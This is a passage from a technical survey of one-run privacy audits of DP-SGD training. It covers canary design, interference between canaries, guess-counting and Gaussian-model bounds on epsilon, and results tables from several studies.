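Telling the auditor all the other coins when it guesses each one might remove the interference caused by not knowing them, but it would make the audit invalid. Suppose an algorithm computes the XOR of 100 coins and publishes it through randomised response with ε = 1, so that the published bit is correct 73% of the time. An auditor who knows the other 99 coins when guessing each one will get all 100 right if the published bit is correct, and all 100 wrong otherwise. No single guess is correct more than 73% of the time, which is the limit for ε = 1. But because the guesses succeed or fail together, the audit would report ε ≥ 3.49 in 73% of runs.

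Keinan and colleagues propose adaptive guessing, in which the auditor learns each coin only after guessing it or abstaining. The guess-counting proof already limits the accuracy of each guess given the earlier coins, so it still holds when the auditor knows them.

An adaptive auditor can do much better than an ordinary one. If an algorithm publishes the XOR of each pair of coins, ordinary guesses are right half the time, but an adaptive auditor can abstain on one coin, learn its value and deduce the other with certainty. If the algorithm instead publishes the exact count of heads in each set of ten coins, an ordinary auditor can be certain only when all ten match. This happens in one set out of 512, which gives an average of about 0.02 certain guesses per set. (Keinan and colleagues report 0.002, which counts one guess in such a set instead of ten.) An adaptive auditor subtracts each revealed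 coin from the count and makes about two certain guesses per set.

Another comparison of the methods simulated a single step of DP-SGD, again with 1,000 coordinates and a true ε of 2. The ordinary lower bound declined beyond five canaries per coordinate, while the adaptive one kept rising.

The published proof has a flaw, however. It allows the auditor to abstain at any point, but the auditor can tell from the revealed coins how many guesses have been right so far. An auditor could guess at random until the score happened to look significant, then abstain on all the remaining canaries. With enough canaries, this would almost always produce a positive lower bound for an algorithm that leaks nothing. Fixing the number of guesses beforehand removes the problem, since each guess is still right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1) given everything the auditor has learned. In the DP-SGD simulation,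 the auditor abstained whenever the evidence was below a fixed threshold. That rule lets the number of guesses depend on the revealed coins, though it was not designed to exploit the flaw.

### Coins as messages over a noisy channel

Xiang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission*, analyse the same problem with information theory. They treat each coin as one bit of a message, the training algorithm as a noisy channel and the auditor as a receiver who tries to recover the message. The channel turns a 0 into a 1 at the false-positive rate α, and a 1 into a 0 at the missed-canary rate β. Privacy means that β cannot fall below f(α), where f is the trade-off curve in terms of missed canaries.

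From this curve they calculate u, the largest possible mutual information between a coin and the guess about it. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much the guess reveals about the coin. With fair coins, the probability of a wrong guess is then at least

h⁻¹(1 − u), where h(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x),

and h⁻¹ takes the solution between 0 and ½. For (ε, 0)-differential privacy, this minimum is 1/(e^ε + 1), which agrees with the limit in the guess-counting theorem. For the Gaussian algorithm with a true ε of 4.38, u is about 0.11 bits, and at least 31% of guesses must be wrong if the auditor never abstains.

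These limits apply to the average over many runs, whatever the dependence between canaries, because averaging over the other canaries' coin flips cannot make it easier to tell whether a particular canary was in the training set.

Xiang and colleagues audit a single run by comparing the observed error rate with the minimum that a trade-off curve allows. This can give a much higher lower bound on ε than guess counting does. Suppose the auditor of the Gaussian algorithm guesses all 100,000 coins and gets the expected 69% right. The guess-counting theorem gives a lower bound of only about 0.8, because randomised response with that ε could be equally accurate. If the auditor knows that the trade-off curve is Gaussian, the same guesses give a bound of about 4.3. The true ε is 4.38, so nearly all of the shortfall in this example comes from not knowing the shape of the curve.

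But the confidence interval that Xiang and colleagues derive for this audit assumes that errors on different coins are independent, and the audit can give false results when they are not. Suppose an algorithm publishes pure noise in 90% of runs, and in the other 10% reports each coin correctly with probability 90%. This algorithm satisfies the Gaussian curve just described, so an audit with 95% confidence should reject that curve in at most 5% of runs. In the 10% of runs that are not pure noise, though, the auditor sees an error rate of about 10% where the curve seems to require at least 31%, and wrongly rejects it. The inequality of Mahloujifar and colleagues also uses the whole curve, but it remains valid under any dependence.

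Xiang and colleagues advise auditors to prevent all dependence between the bits, which they call interference. Separate training runs guarantee that there is none. In a single run of DP-SGD, an auditor can choose canaries that are unlikely to affect one another, but cannot confirm from that run alone that the errors are independent.

### How trained networks differ

The simulated canaries have gradients that are random or occupy separate coordinates by design, whereas the gradients of ordinary examples in a network depend on the data and the architecture. Mislabelled images that share a wrong label may push the weights in similar directions, and a larger network will not necessarily reduce that overlap. If every pair of unit gradients had a dot product of 0.1, the noise in their scores would have a correlation of 0.1 in any number of dimensions. Even 100,000 such canaries would then be equivalent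 to fewer than ten independent ones. Having millions of weights therefore does not guarantee that a network will show the measured decline with d.

Simulations that add fixed gradient vectors also keep each canary's contribution the same, whatever else is in the sum. In DP-SGD, a canary's gradient depends on the current weights, which depend on the canaries in earlier batches. Training on one mislabelled image could reduce the gradient of a similar one, or the network might be unable to memorise all the mislabelled images. The simulations leave out both effects, so they cannot predict how many canaries a real training set can hold before they become harder to detect.

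The simulations compare each lower bound with the true ε for exactly what the auditor sees. For a network whose intermediate steps stay hidden, researchers usually have only a proved upper bound that assumes an attacker who sees every step. The true ε for someone who sees only the final model may be much lower. If an audit of such a network returned 2.7 against a proved ε of 4.4, the gap would be about the same size as in the Gaussian simulation, but researchers could not divide it into parts in the same way.

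## Experiments on DP-SGD training runs with many canaries

Steinke and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with DP-SGD to test their guess-counting theorem. Their 2023 results, which set the pattern for later work, showed that a single run gives a useful lower bound when the auditor sees every training step and a much lower one when the auditor sees only the final model.

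### White-box audits

The white-box audits added 5,000 Dirac canaries to the training data, each with its gradient at a different coordinate. The canaries lowered the network's accuracy on test images only slightly, from 78% to 76% at a proved ε of 8. The lower bounds on ε were 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5 for proved values of 1, 2, 4 and 8.

A shortfall of this size is to be expected even if the canaries do not affect one another at all. Suppose that each of 5,000 canaries gives an independent Gaussian score, and that included and excluded canaries differ by exactly as much as the proved ε allows at δ = 10⁻⁵. The auditor fixes the best number of guesses beforehand and gets the expected number right. The guess-counting theorem then gives the bounds on the right:

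| Proved ε | Reported lower bound | Bound for ideal Gaussian scores |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

At ε = 4 and ε = 8, the real audit did about as well as the ideal one, so the looseness of the theorem can account for nearly the whole gap. At ε = 1 and ε = 2, the reported bounds are higher than the ideal ones. Luck may have contributed, as may trying several numbers of guesses and reporting the best result. This selection could also hide a little interference at the larger values of ε.

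Adding canaries steadily raised the white-box bound, but with diminishing gains. Adding ordinary training examples made no difference. Steinke and colleagues suggest that gradient canaries create nearly worst-case conditions whatever else is in the data, and a rough calculation supports this. If a clipped gradient of length c is spread over a million weights, its typical size at each weight is c/1,000. Even 4,000 such gradients in random directions add a variance of 0.004c² to a canary's coordinate, while DP-SGD's noise has variance σ²c², so the ordinary examples hardly matter when σ is 1 or more. Canaries at separate coordinates also do not overlap with each other, so *Sequential Auditing for f-Differential Privacy* (2026) uses the same design to bring the scores closer to independence.

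### Black-box audits and the effect of more data

In the black-box audits, the canaries were images from the CIFAR-10 test set, either mislabelled or with their correct labels. Steinke and colleagues first used training sets made up only of canaries. As the number of canaries grew, the lower bound rose and then fell. They suggest that a few canaries give too few observations for a confident bound, while the network lacks the capacity to memorise a large number.

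The point about few observations follows from simple arithmetic, but the point about capacity is less certain. Every added canary also enlarged the training set, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the number of canaries from that of the amount of data. A network of this type can also memorise many wrong labels. In *Detectability without Interference*, Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as canaries and trained a Wide ResNet without privacy on about half of them, along with the ordinary images. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the auditor detected every included canary. In private training, clipping and noise are more likely than network size to limit memorisation.

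Steinke and colleagues then added ordinary images that were always in the training set, and the black-box bound fell sharply. They suggest that someone who sees only the final model may learn far less than the proved ε allows, or that the attack may be too weak to find what leaks. The ordinary images may also protect these particular canaries. Training on them teaches the network to classify a correctly labelled canary even when it was left out, and works against the wrong label of a mislabelled one. Both effects shrink the difference in loss the auditor looks for, without necessarily protecting a more unusual example.

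### Sixteen canaries in each of many runs

Pillutla and colleagues tested their correlation-based intervals on models trained with DP-SGD on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and Purchase-100, a set of shopping records. With 16 canaries per model, they needed fewer training runs to reach the same lower bound than with one. The number of runs fell by an average factor of 2.3 when the canaries were poisoned inputs and 3.0 when they were random gradients. At those rates, an audit that needed 1,000 runs with one canary would need about 430 or 330 with 16.

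Sixteen independent canaries that did not interfere could have saved much more. The shortfall isn't a measure of interference alone, because the interval also widens to allow for uncertainty about the canaries' correlation. The larger saving for random gradients fits the simulations, in which random directions in a large space barely overlap. But inserting a gradient also requires more access than inserting an input, so overlap is not the only difference between the two kinds of canary.

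### Dependence between audit examples

Liu and Xiong (2025) argue in *UniAud* that dependence between canaries weakens one-run audits at two stages. During training, the network learns a common rule from similar images with the same label, so it relies less on memorising any one of them. During the test, the auditor ranks all the scores together, so the guess about one canary depends on the scores of the others. Both effects can lower the bound, but neither makes it invalid.

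They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 at a proved ε of 8. When the canaries were ordinary images, adding more of them lowered both the bound and the probability that an included canary outscored an excluded one. When the canaries were mislabelled images, adding more tended to raise the bound, though erratically. In a toy experiment, they built each example from random noise and a component fixed by its label. Removing the label component made it easier to tell which examples had been in the training set.

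These results concern generalisation at least as much as correlation. A network that has learned how images relate to labels will classify an excluded image correctly, so including that image in training changes its loss very little. The same would happen with a single canary among ordinary images. Liu and Xiong do not report correlations between scores across repeated runs, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of canaries on one another.

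They address this by training the network only on random canaries, so that it has no rule to learn. Each canary is a vector of 1,000 random numbers with one of 1,000 labels chosen at random. The auditor draws a second random label for the same vector, compares the loss on the two labels and guesses which one was used in training. This removes differences between easy and hard vectors from the score, although the auditor still ranks the canaries to decide when to abstain.

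With 2,000 canaries and a two-layer network, the lower bounds on ε were 1.09 when the proved ε was 1 and 3.06 when it was 8. For mislabelled CIFAR-10 images in a convolutional network, the corresponding bounds were 0.74 and 1.22. When Liu and Xiong switched off the privacy protection, the auditor guessed all 10,000 random canaries correctly, which is further evidence against a simple capacity limit. With privacy on, however, the bound usually rose and then fell as they added canaries, and it was highest with between 500 and 2,000. These training sets also consisted only of canaries, so the decline is ambiguous in the same way as in the 2023 experiment.

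A lower bound of 1.09 for a proved ε of 1 does not necessarily show a privacy violation, because swapping labels tests privacy under replacement, where ε can be up to twice the add-or-remove value that DP-SGD accounting usually gives. For the same reason, the 3.06 at ε = 8 is not directly comparable with the 3.5 that Steinke and colleagues obtained.

Liu and Xiong attribute some of their improvement to a variant with "orthogonal" vectors. The published recipe multiplies random unit vectors by a random orthogonal matrix, which only rotates them, so their directions overlap as much as those of any other random vectors. The variant's advantage over their Gaussian vectors must come from something else, perhaps the scale of the inputs. Liu and Xiong also find that bounds improve when the vectors have more dimensions than there are canaries, which is better evidence that overlap matters.

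A network trained on random vectors is useful only for testing the DP-SGD code. For networks that also have to be accurate, Liu and Xiong stamp a small random pattern on some real images and add an output layer that learns a random tag for each pattern. With a pre-trained image model, this raised the lower bound considerably and barely reduced accuracy. The developer has to train the extra layer, so an outsider could not run this audit alone.

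### Canaries optimised through training

Most black-box auditors keep real images in the training set and look for better canaries. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, adjust the pixels of the canaries directly. A metagradient describes how the result of a whole training run would change if the training data changed slightly. Starting with 1,000 real images, they repeat the following steps 500 times:

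1. Split the canaries at random into two halves, and train a small network without privacy on the ordinary images and one half.
2. Subtract the loss on the excluded canaries from the loss on the included ones.
3. Work backwards through the training run to find how each canary pixel affects this difference.
4. Change the pixels to make the difference more negative.

The random split discourages some interference between canaries. If an excluded canary has a low loss because similar canaries were included, the difference between included and excluded losses shrinks, and the next optimisation step changes the pixels to restore it. The optimisation takes 96 to 120 hours on one A100 GPU, but an auditor can reuse the canaries for larger networks and different values of ε.

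The table gives average lower bounds over five audits of a Wide ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. Each audit used 1,000 canaries, 49,000 ordinary images and the trade-off-curve method of Mahloujifar and colleagues.

| Proved ε | Random images | Mislabelled images | Metagradient canaries | Maximum-gradient canaries |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
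| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.26 |

A reviewer suggested the maximum-gradient canaries, which are images changed until their gradient in a separately trained network is as long as possible. This makes sense for DP-SGD, which shortens long gradients but doesn't lengthen short ones, so an image with a short gradient uses only part of the influence that the guarantee allows. These canaries usually beat the much more elaborate metagradient method on CIFAR-10 but were usually worse on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

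Better canaries therefore detect leakage that standard ones miss, which supports the explanation that weak attacks cause part of the black-box gap. The improvement was larger when Boglioni and colleagues started with a network pre-trained on public images. With that network, at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, the metagradient canaries gave 1.21 and the maximum-gradient canaries 1.79, compared with less than 0.7 for random or mislabelled images. At ε = 1, the noise hid nearly all of the signal, and differences between canary types were inconsistent.

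The smallest bounds should be interpreted with caution. Boglioni and colleagues varied the number of guesses in steps of ten and kept the best result. When they used the older guess-counting theorem with random MNIST images, the average bound was 0.21 at ε = 8 and 0.22 at ε = 1, with similar values in between. A measure of leakage should fall as the noise increases, but this bound stayed level, which suggests that it mostly reflects chance and the selection of the best result. With the trade-off-curve method, the same type of canary gave bounds of almost zero at every ε tested.

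### Choosing canaries that do not interfere

Dagréou and colleagues optimise for low interference explicitly. Their method, IBIS, first selects suitable images from the training set and then alters them. The selection uses influence functions, which estimate how the model would change if one training example were removed. For a loss ℓ, the influence of example z′ on example z is

I(z, z′) = ∇ℓ(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z′),

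where ∇ℓ is the gradient with respect to the weights and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing z′ from n training examples raises the loss on z by about I(z, z′)/n. The self-influence I(z, z) therefore estimates how detectable an image is, and I(z, z′) estimates how much another canary disturbs its score. The formula is derived for a model at the unique minimum of a convex loss, so for a neural network it is an approximation.

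IBIS keeps the 10,000 training images with the highest self-influence and starts the canary set with the highest of all. It then adds one image at a time, choosing the one with the largest ratio

I(z, z) / max I(z, z′),

where the maximum is over the canaries already chosen. An image that is easy to detect but resembles an earlier choice has a large denominator and gets passed over. Only other canaries count in the denominator, because the ordinary images are present in every run and shift a score by a constant amount. The published rule does ignore one kind of disturbance. It uses the signed influence, so a strong negative influence never enters the maximum, although a canary that raises another's loss disturbs the audit just as much.

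The next stage alters the images while keeping their labels fixed. It optimizes the images to maximize the difference in their loss between a model trained with all 1,000 canaries and a model trained with none. This takes much less computation than the metagradient method, which retrains after every random split, because IBIS can update one model continually as the canaries change. The whole procedure takes 1.2 GPU-hours on CIFAR-10.

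However, comparing training on all the canaries with training on none can favour canaries that work badly in the audit. Suppose the canaries were a thousand similar pictures of a striped pattern, all labelled "frog". A model trained on all of them would have a low loss on each, so they would score highly on the objective. In the audit, a model trained on half of them would learn to label the striped pattern "frog" and have a low loss on the excluded half too. IBIS therefore adds a penalty for canaries that the network represents in similar ways.

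Dagréou and colleagues derive the penalty from linear regression. Let X be the matrix of training inputs and K = XᵀX. If r₁ is the prediction error on canary x₁ before it joins the training set, adding it changes the prediction for canary x₂ by

−r₁ · x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ / (1 + x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₁).

The change is zero when x₁ᵀK⁻¹x₂ = 0. The last layer of a neural network is also a linear model, whose inputs are the features from the earlier layers, so IBIS penalises the squared dot product of the feature vectors of every pair of canaries.

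This penalty simplifies the condition it comes from by leaving out K⁻¹, so two canaries with a dot product of zero can still affect each other if the features of the ordinary data are correlated. The last layer of this Wide ResNet has 256 features, so at most 256 nonzero feature vectors can be mutually orthogonal. With 1,000 canaries, even the best possible arrangement has a typical cosine of about 0.05 between pairs.

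### What the ablations say about interference

Dagréou and colleagues tested the parts of IBIS on CIFAR-10 networks trained without differential privacy. Altering the images without the penalty helped only moderately, even from a good starting set. Adding the penalty helped substantially, and more so when the starting set came from the ratio rule than from self-influence alone.

They also measured interference directly. For a canary z and a random subset S of the other canaries, let Δ(z, S) be the change in z's score when z is added to the training set alongside S. Without interference, Δ would be the same for every S, so they divided its variance over S by the square of its mean. The penalty reduced this ratio about tenfold, and the TPR at a 5% FPR rose from 11% to 31%.

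That is the most direct evidence that interference matters in trained networks, but the ratio depends on both the variance and the average change in score. If the penalty tripled the average change and did not affect the variance, the ratio would fall ninefold even though the disturbance was no smaller. Random differences between training runs may also contribute to the variance. The estimates come from 20 canaries per set and ten subsets for each. They support the conclusion that canaries became easier to detect relative to the disturbance from other canaries, but they do not show how much of the rise in TPR came from removing interference.

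Ordinary mislabelled images were fairly good canaries in these networks, with a TPR of 22% on CIFAR-10 and 33% on CIFAR-100. IBIS reached 31% and 35%, so its advantage on CIFAR-100 was small. The metagradient canaries reached only 15% on CIFAR-10, less than the mislabelled images, although they did better in private training.

Dagréou and colleagues adapted the optimisation to DP-SGD by accounting for clipping. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the lower bound over 15 audits with the trade-off-curve method.

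| Proved ε | IBIS | Metagradient | Random | Mislabelled |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.98 ± 0.38 | 0.86 ± 0.30 | 0.21 ± 0.20 | 0.45 ± 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.21 ± 0.21 | 0.38 ± 0.32 | 0.25 ± 0.32 | 0.16 ± 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.18 ± 0.26 | 0.32 ± 0.31 | 0.15 ± 0.17 | 0.11 ± 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.13 ± 0.17 | 0.12 ± 0.13 | 0.08 ± 0.14 | 0.09 ± 0.11 |

Both kinds of optimised canary clearly helped at ε = 10. At ε = 4 and below, the differences are small compared with the variation from run to run. IBIS has no advantage over the metagradient canaries at any ε, and its main benefit in private training is that its canaries take about an hour to make instead of several days. The interference measurements used networks trained without privacy, so they don't show how much interference remains after DP-SGD clips the gradients and adds noise.

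### The remaining gap to multi-run audits

Dagréou and colleagues also compared IBIS with a multi-run audit, again without differential privacy. The multi-run audit trained 1,288 models and used a single canary optimised with another method, OptiFluence. Its TPR was 72% at an FPR of 5%, compared with 31% for IBIS. The multi-run audit took about 170 GPU-hours, including the time to make the canary, while the one-run audit with IBIS took about 1.3 GPU-hours.

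Interference is only one possible reason for the gap between 72% and 31%. The multi-run figure describes one optimised canary, whereas the one-run figure is an average over 1,000. The multi-run auditor can also set a threshold for that canary alone. In one run, all the canaries share a threshold, so an excluded canary that is easy to classify can outscore an included one that is hard to classify. Steinke and colleagues name this as a limitation of their attack, and Liu and colleagues try to strengthen one-run attacks with quantile regression.

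Isolating interference would require testing the same canaries alone and together. None of these studies did so under DP-SGD. Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues came closest when they varied the number of pairs per model, but the examples may have differed between their designs. Dagréou and colleagues held a canary fixed while changing the others, but always included many others in the training set.

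The experiment would take a lot of compute but would be feasible for small networks. An auditor could train 1,000 models, flipping a coin in each run to decide whether to include each of 1,000 canaries, which would give a TPR and an FPR for every canary. The auditor would then pick a few of these canaries and train another 1,000 models for each one, with no other canaries present. Any loss of TPR in the shared runs at the same FPR would be due to the other canaries. At the 0.13 GPU-hours per run that Dagréou and colleagues report for training without privacy, the shared runs would take about 130 GPU-hours, and each canary tested alone would take another 130.

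### Interpreting a low bound

With the best canaries at ε = 10, IBIS had a TPR of 9.4% at an FPR of 5%. A Gaussian trade-off curve with the same ε allows a TPR of about 64% at that FPR. Unlike in the white-box audits, statistical corrections explain little of this gap, because the measured TPR is far below the limit even before any correction.

Three situations could produce the same rate. Each canary might be much easier to detect if the other 999 were not obscuring it. The final model might contain more information about each canary than the canary's loss reveals, so that a better attack would succeed. Or the final model might contain so little information about any example that no attack could do much better. The auditor would calculate the same lower bound in each case, and adding more canaries of the same kind would not identify the cause.

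When a new canary design raises the bound, the old one must have missed some leakage, but the new canaries may be easier to detect individually, less affected by the others, or both. Better statistics can also raise the bound without changing the canaries, as when Agrawal and colleagues model the scores as Gaussian.

Switching off the noise is a useful but inconclusive check on the attack. An attack that detects every canary without noise may still miss a weak signal in a private model, and interference may matter there even if it is harmless when the signal is strong. A low detection rate does not imply formal privacy either. In the networks that Dagréou and colleagues trained without privacy, the TPR for mislabelled images was 100% in one set-up and 22% in another. The second set-up used random image crops and flips, averaged the weights over time and trained for 20 passes through the data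 instead of 50, none of which provides differential privacy.

A low bound can also reflect protection that covers only the canaries. Modi and colleagues audited a defence in one run, using 500 mislabelled CIFAR-10 images as canaries. The defence filtered out about 75% of them, and the lower bound fell substantially. The filter would also protect someone whose data resembled those canaries, but an unusual example with a correct label might pass through it and remain as exposed as before.

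## Audits that treat canary scores as independent Gaussian draws

Guess counting discards much of the information in a canary's score, because a score far above the threshold counts the same as one just above it. An auditor who knows the shape of the score distribution can use the scores themselves. Nasr and colleagues' *Tight Auditing* explains that if data are Gaussian, a small sample is enough to estimate the mean and variance, which determine how often rare values occur. When an auditor applies this idea to the canaries of a single run, they again assume that the scores are independent, now as part of an explicit model of the training algorithm.

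### Random directions and cosine scores

Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, treated canary scores as independent Gaussian draws in federated learning, where users' devices compute updates to a shared model and a server adds them up. The privacy guarantee covers everything one user contributes, so the canaries are artificial users. Each has a random direction and sends an update of the clipping length in that direction whenever it takes part in training.

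Their analysis starts with a single noisy sum. Let u₁, …, u_K be the canaries, drawn as random unit vectors in d dimensions. Let r be the sum of the canaries, the real updates and Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The score of canary i is the cosine of its angle with r:

g_i = (u_i · r) / ‖r‖.

The cosine between the code's output vector and a random direction that was not in the sum has mean 0 and variance 1/d, and in high dimensions its distribution is almost exactly Gaussian. This is true for any output vector, so the auditor needs no excluded canaries. For the included canaries, the auditor fits a Gaussian to the K cosines, then calculates ε from the two Gaussians at the chosen δ.

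In high dimensions, noise accounts for most of the length of r, so that length is close to σ√d. For an included canary, u_i · r is 1 on average. When multiplied by √d, the included cosines therefore have a mean of about 1/σ and a variance of about 1, and the excluded ones have mean 0 and variance 1. These are the two Gaussians in the privacy proof. Andrew and colleagues prove that the estimate converges to the true ε as d and K grow, if K grows more slowly than d and the sum of the real updates is not too long. In simulations with a million dimensions, 1,000 canaries and a true ε of 3, the estimates averaged 2.96 with a standard deviation of 0.15.

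The theorem allows dependent scores if their correlations are small enough for the averages to converge. The published proof mistakenly treats the scores of two canaries as uncorrelated. The dot product of the two canaries appears in both scores, which gives the unscaled scores a covariance of 1/d. Correcting this doubles one term in the variance of the average, but the term still tends to zero.

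Andrew and colleagues believe that the scores behave like independent Gaussians in high dimensions, but this remains unproved. They point out that showing each score is Gaussian would not be enough. If all the canaries had the same score within a run, and only that common value varied between runs, the auditor would measure zero variance and the method would fail. The theorem gives no confidence level for a finite number of canaries, and it covers one noisy sum instead of many rounds of training. Andrew and colleagues therefore warn against reading the estimate as a formal bound.

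The main experiment used a word-prediction model with 4.1 million weights, trained on data from 341,000 users plus 1,000 canaries. When the auditor could see every update, each canary's score was its largest cosine similarity to the update in any round.

| Proved ε | Estimate from every update | Estimate from final model | 95% lower bound from final model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 382 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
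| 100 | 89 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.7 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 is above the proved upper bound of 300, which confirms that these figures are not lower bounds. The last column gives lower bounds, but they rely on a binomial interval that assumes the included canaries are independent.

Two of the paper's checks test different parts of the independent-Gaussian assumption. Tests for Gaussian shape on 15 sets of cosines found no significant departure at the 1% level. These tests cannot detect a shift common to all the canaries in a run, because the shifted scores would still form a Gaussian. The other check, which can detect dependence, compared estimates from one run with 1,000 canaries to estimates from ten runs with 100 canaries each, and repeated the comparison 50 times at each of two noise levels. The estimates had nearly the same distribution in both designs. If canaries in the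 same run had a correlation of only 0.002, the variance of the average score would have been 2.5 times as large in the single-run design, a difference that 50 repetitions could probably have revealed. This is good evidence that the scores are nearly independent in one model, with random directions and correct code.

### The summed score and its two Gaussians

Agrawal and colleagues apply a Gaussian model to white-box audits of DP-SGD. At each step t, the auditor takes the dot product of the noisy gradient sum with the direction of the canary's gradient. Call the result X_t. The canary's score after T steps is

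S = (X₁ + … + X_T) / √T.

In the model, X_t consists of Gaussian noise with standard deviation σc, plus the clipping length c if the canary is in that step's batch, which happens with probability q. An included canary contributes about Tq times, so the scores have these means and variances:

| Canary | Mean | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|
| Excluded | 0 | σ²c² |
| Included | √T · qc | σ²c² + q(1 − q)c² |

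The extra variance comes from the random number of batches that contain the canary. An excluded canary's score is exactly Gaussian, while an included canary's score is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem because it sums thousands of small contributions. At the published settings for ε = 8, the estimated error of this approximation more than four standard deviations from the mean is about 2 × 10⁻⁸, far below the δ of 10⁻⁵.

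The auditor estimates the means and variances from the run instead of trusting the settings, so a wrong noise level will show up in the result. The procedure is as follows:

1. Compute the mean and variance of the included scores and of the excluded scores.
2. Construct a region that should contain all four true parameters with 95% confidence.
3. For each pair of Gaussians in the region, find the smallest ε that satisfies the definition of differential privacy at the chosen δ.
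4. Report the lowest of these values.

A simple confidence region for the four parameters is a box made from their standard confidence intervals. If the model is right, the box is valid for any number of canaries. The main results instead use an ellipsoid estimated by resampling the canaries. It gives higher lower bounds, but its 95% confidence level holds only approximately, for large samples. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the higher bounds to correlation between the estimated means and variances. Those estimates are uncorrelated under their model, so a likelier reason is that the ellipsoid excludes the corners of the box, where several parameters take their least favourable values at once.

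On a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with 5,000 Dirac canaries and a proved ε of 8, the Gaussian audit gave a lower bound of 6.65. Audits that count guesses gave lower bounds of 4.70 on the same task with the trade-off-curve method of Mahloujifar and colleagues, and 3.33 with the original theorem of Steinke and colleagues. The Gaussian audit did better with 100 canaries than the other two did with nearly 2,500.

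Even unlimited canaries would not close all of the remaining gap. With T = 2,500, q = 0.0819, σ = 2.62 and c = 1, the included scores have a mean of 4.1 and a standard deviation of 2.64. Two Gaussians with exactly the predicted parameters have an ε of only about 7.5. Summing scores across steps therefore loses a little information, and the loss seems to grow when each canary takes part in fewer steps. With a batch size of 1,024 instead of 4,096, the bound fell to 4.5. *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run* (Xiang et al.) also found that lower sampling rates made auditing harder.

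The high bound depends on extrapolation. At δ = 10⁻⁵, scores more than about 5.5 noise standard deviations above zero determine ε. Even among included canaries, only about four in 100,000 score that high. With about 2,500 included canaries, the auditor will usually see no such score and must infer its probability from the centres of the two distributions.

### When separate coordinates make scores independent

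Suppose each Dirac canary has a coordinate of its own. The score of canary i is then

S_i = (1/√T) · Σ_t (c · B_{t,i} + h_{t,i} + σc · G_{t,i}),

where B_{t,i} is 1 if the canary is in the batch at step t and 0 otherwise, G_{t,i} is the standard Gaussian noise at its coordinate, and h_{t,i} is the sum of all other clipped gradients there. Correct DP-SGD draws the noise separately for each coordinate and samples each example separately. If every h_{t,i} is zero, no random quantity in S_i appears in any other canary's score, so the scores are exactly independent. The changing weights do not matter, because a Dirac canary has the same gradient at every step.

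The argument holds only if each canary has its own coordinate. Two canaries on the same coordinate would have identical scores, so the model does not fit the design that *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* recommends, which puts several canaries on each coordinate. Noise correlated from one step to the next is less of a problem. Agrawal and colleagues extend their audit to training methods with such noise by undoing the correlation before computing the scores.

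The condition on other gradients is harder to meet. The terms h_{t,i} and h_{t,j} come from the same batch of ordinary images and the same weights, so they can rise and fall together. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a Dirac canary does not remove this background, but assume it is zero. In a real network, ordinary images also affect the weights used as the canaries' coordinates. Even a small background could matter, since a correlation of 0.01 makes thousands of canaries equivalent to fewer than 100 independent ones. However, a shift common to included and excluded canaries would cancel.

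No similar argument justifies treating the loss scores of a black-box audit as independent Gaussian draws. A canary's loss depends on many weights at once, so noise in the same coordinates affects the losses of different canaries. The auditor cannot reserve part of the network for each image, and canaries can affect one another's losses through training. There is also no reason to expect the losses to follow one Gaussian distribution, because some images are easier to classify than others. The central limit theorem applies to a sum of noisy observations over many steps, whereas the loss is a nonlinear function of the final weights. The cosine audit can use the final model because its auditor sees the weights, which still contain the sum of the canaries' updates. An auditor who sees only losses cannot recover that sum.

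### What the checks on real scores can detect

To test whether the background matters, Agrawal and colleagues compared a real DP-SGD run with 500 simulations that had no background. They divided the excluded canaries' scores by the noise standard deviation and plotted the quantiles of these scaled scores against those of a standard Gaussian. The quantiles matched except in the extreme tails, where there were few scores.

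This check mainly tests the shape of the scores' distribution. Shuffling the scores among the canaries would leave the plot unchanged, so it cannot show which ones move together. It can reveal one form of dependence, a shift common to all the scores, because the model predicts a mean of exactly zero. A common shift of 0.1 standard deviations would be about five times the standard error of the mean for 2,500 scores and would displace the whole line. The plot is therefore evidence against a large common shift in the run tested. But one run provides only one observation of anything that varies between runs, and the 500 simulations provide no more, because their scores are independent by construction. The check also leaves out the included canaries, whose signal might vary from run to run.

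Another plot shows the standardised scores in order of canary number. The absence of a trend supports only the claim that all the canaries' scores have the same distribution, although the appendix introduces the plot as a visualisation of independence.

Repeated runs would allow a direct test of independence. If the scores of m excluded canaries are independent, their average has variance σ²c²/m across runs, and a larger variance would reveal positive correlation. Fifty runs would give a useful estimate of this variance with far less compute than an ordinary multi-run audit.

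### Auditing faulty code with a model of correct code

The argument that canary scores are independent assumes that the code draws its noise and batches correctly, but audits are meant to find mistakes in code. Faulty code may violate the independent Gaussian model as well as the privacy guarantee. Agrawal and colleagues therefore test audits on three deliberate faults, each in code that claims ε = 8. An audit detects the fault if its lower bound on ε is above 8.

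| Implementation | True ε | Guess-counting theorem | Trade-off curve | Gaussian model |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the actual clipping length | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
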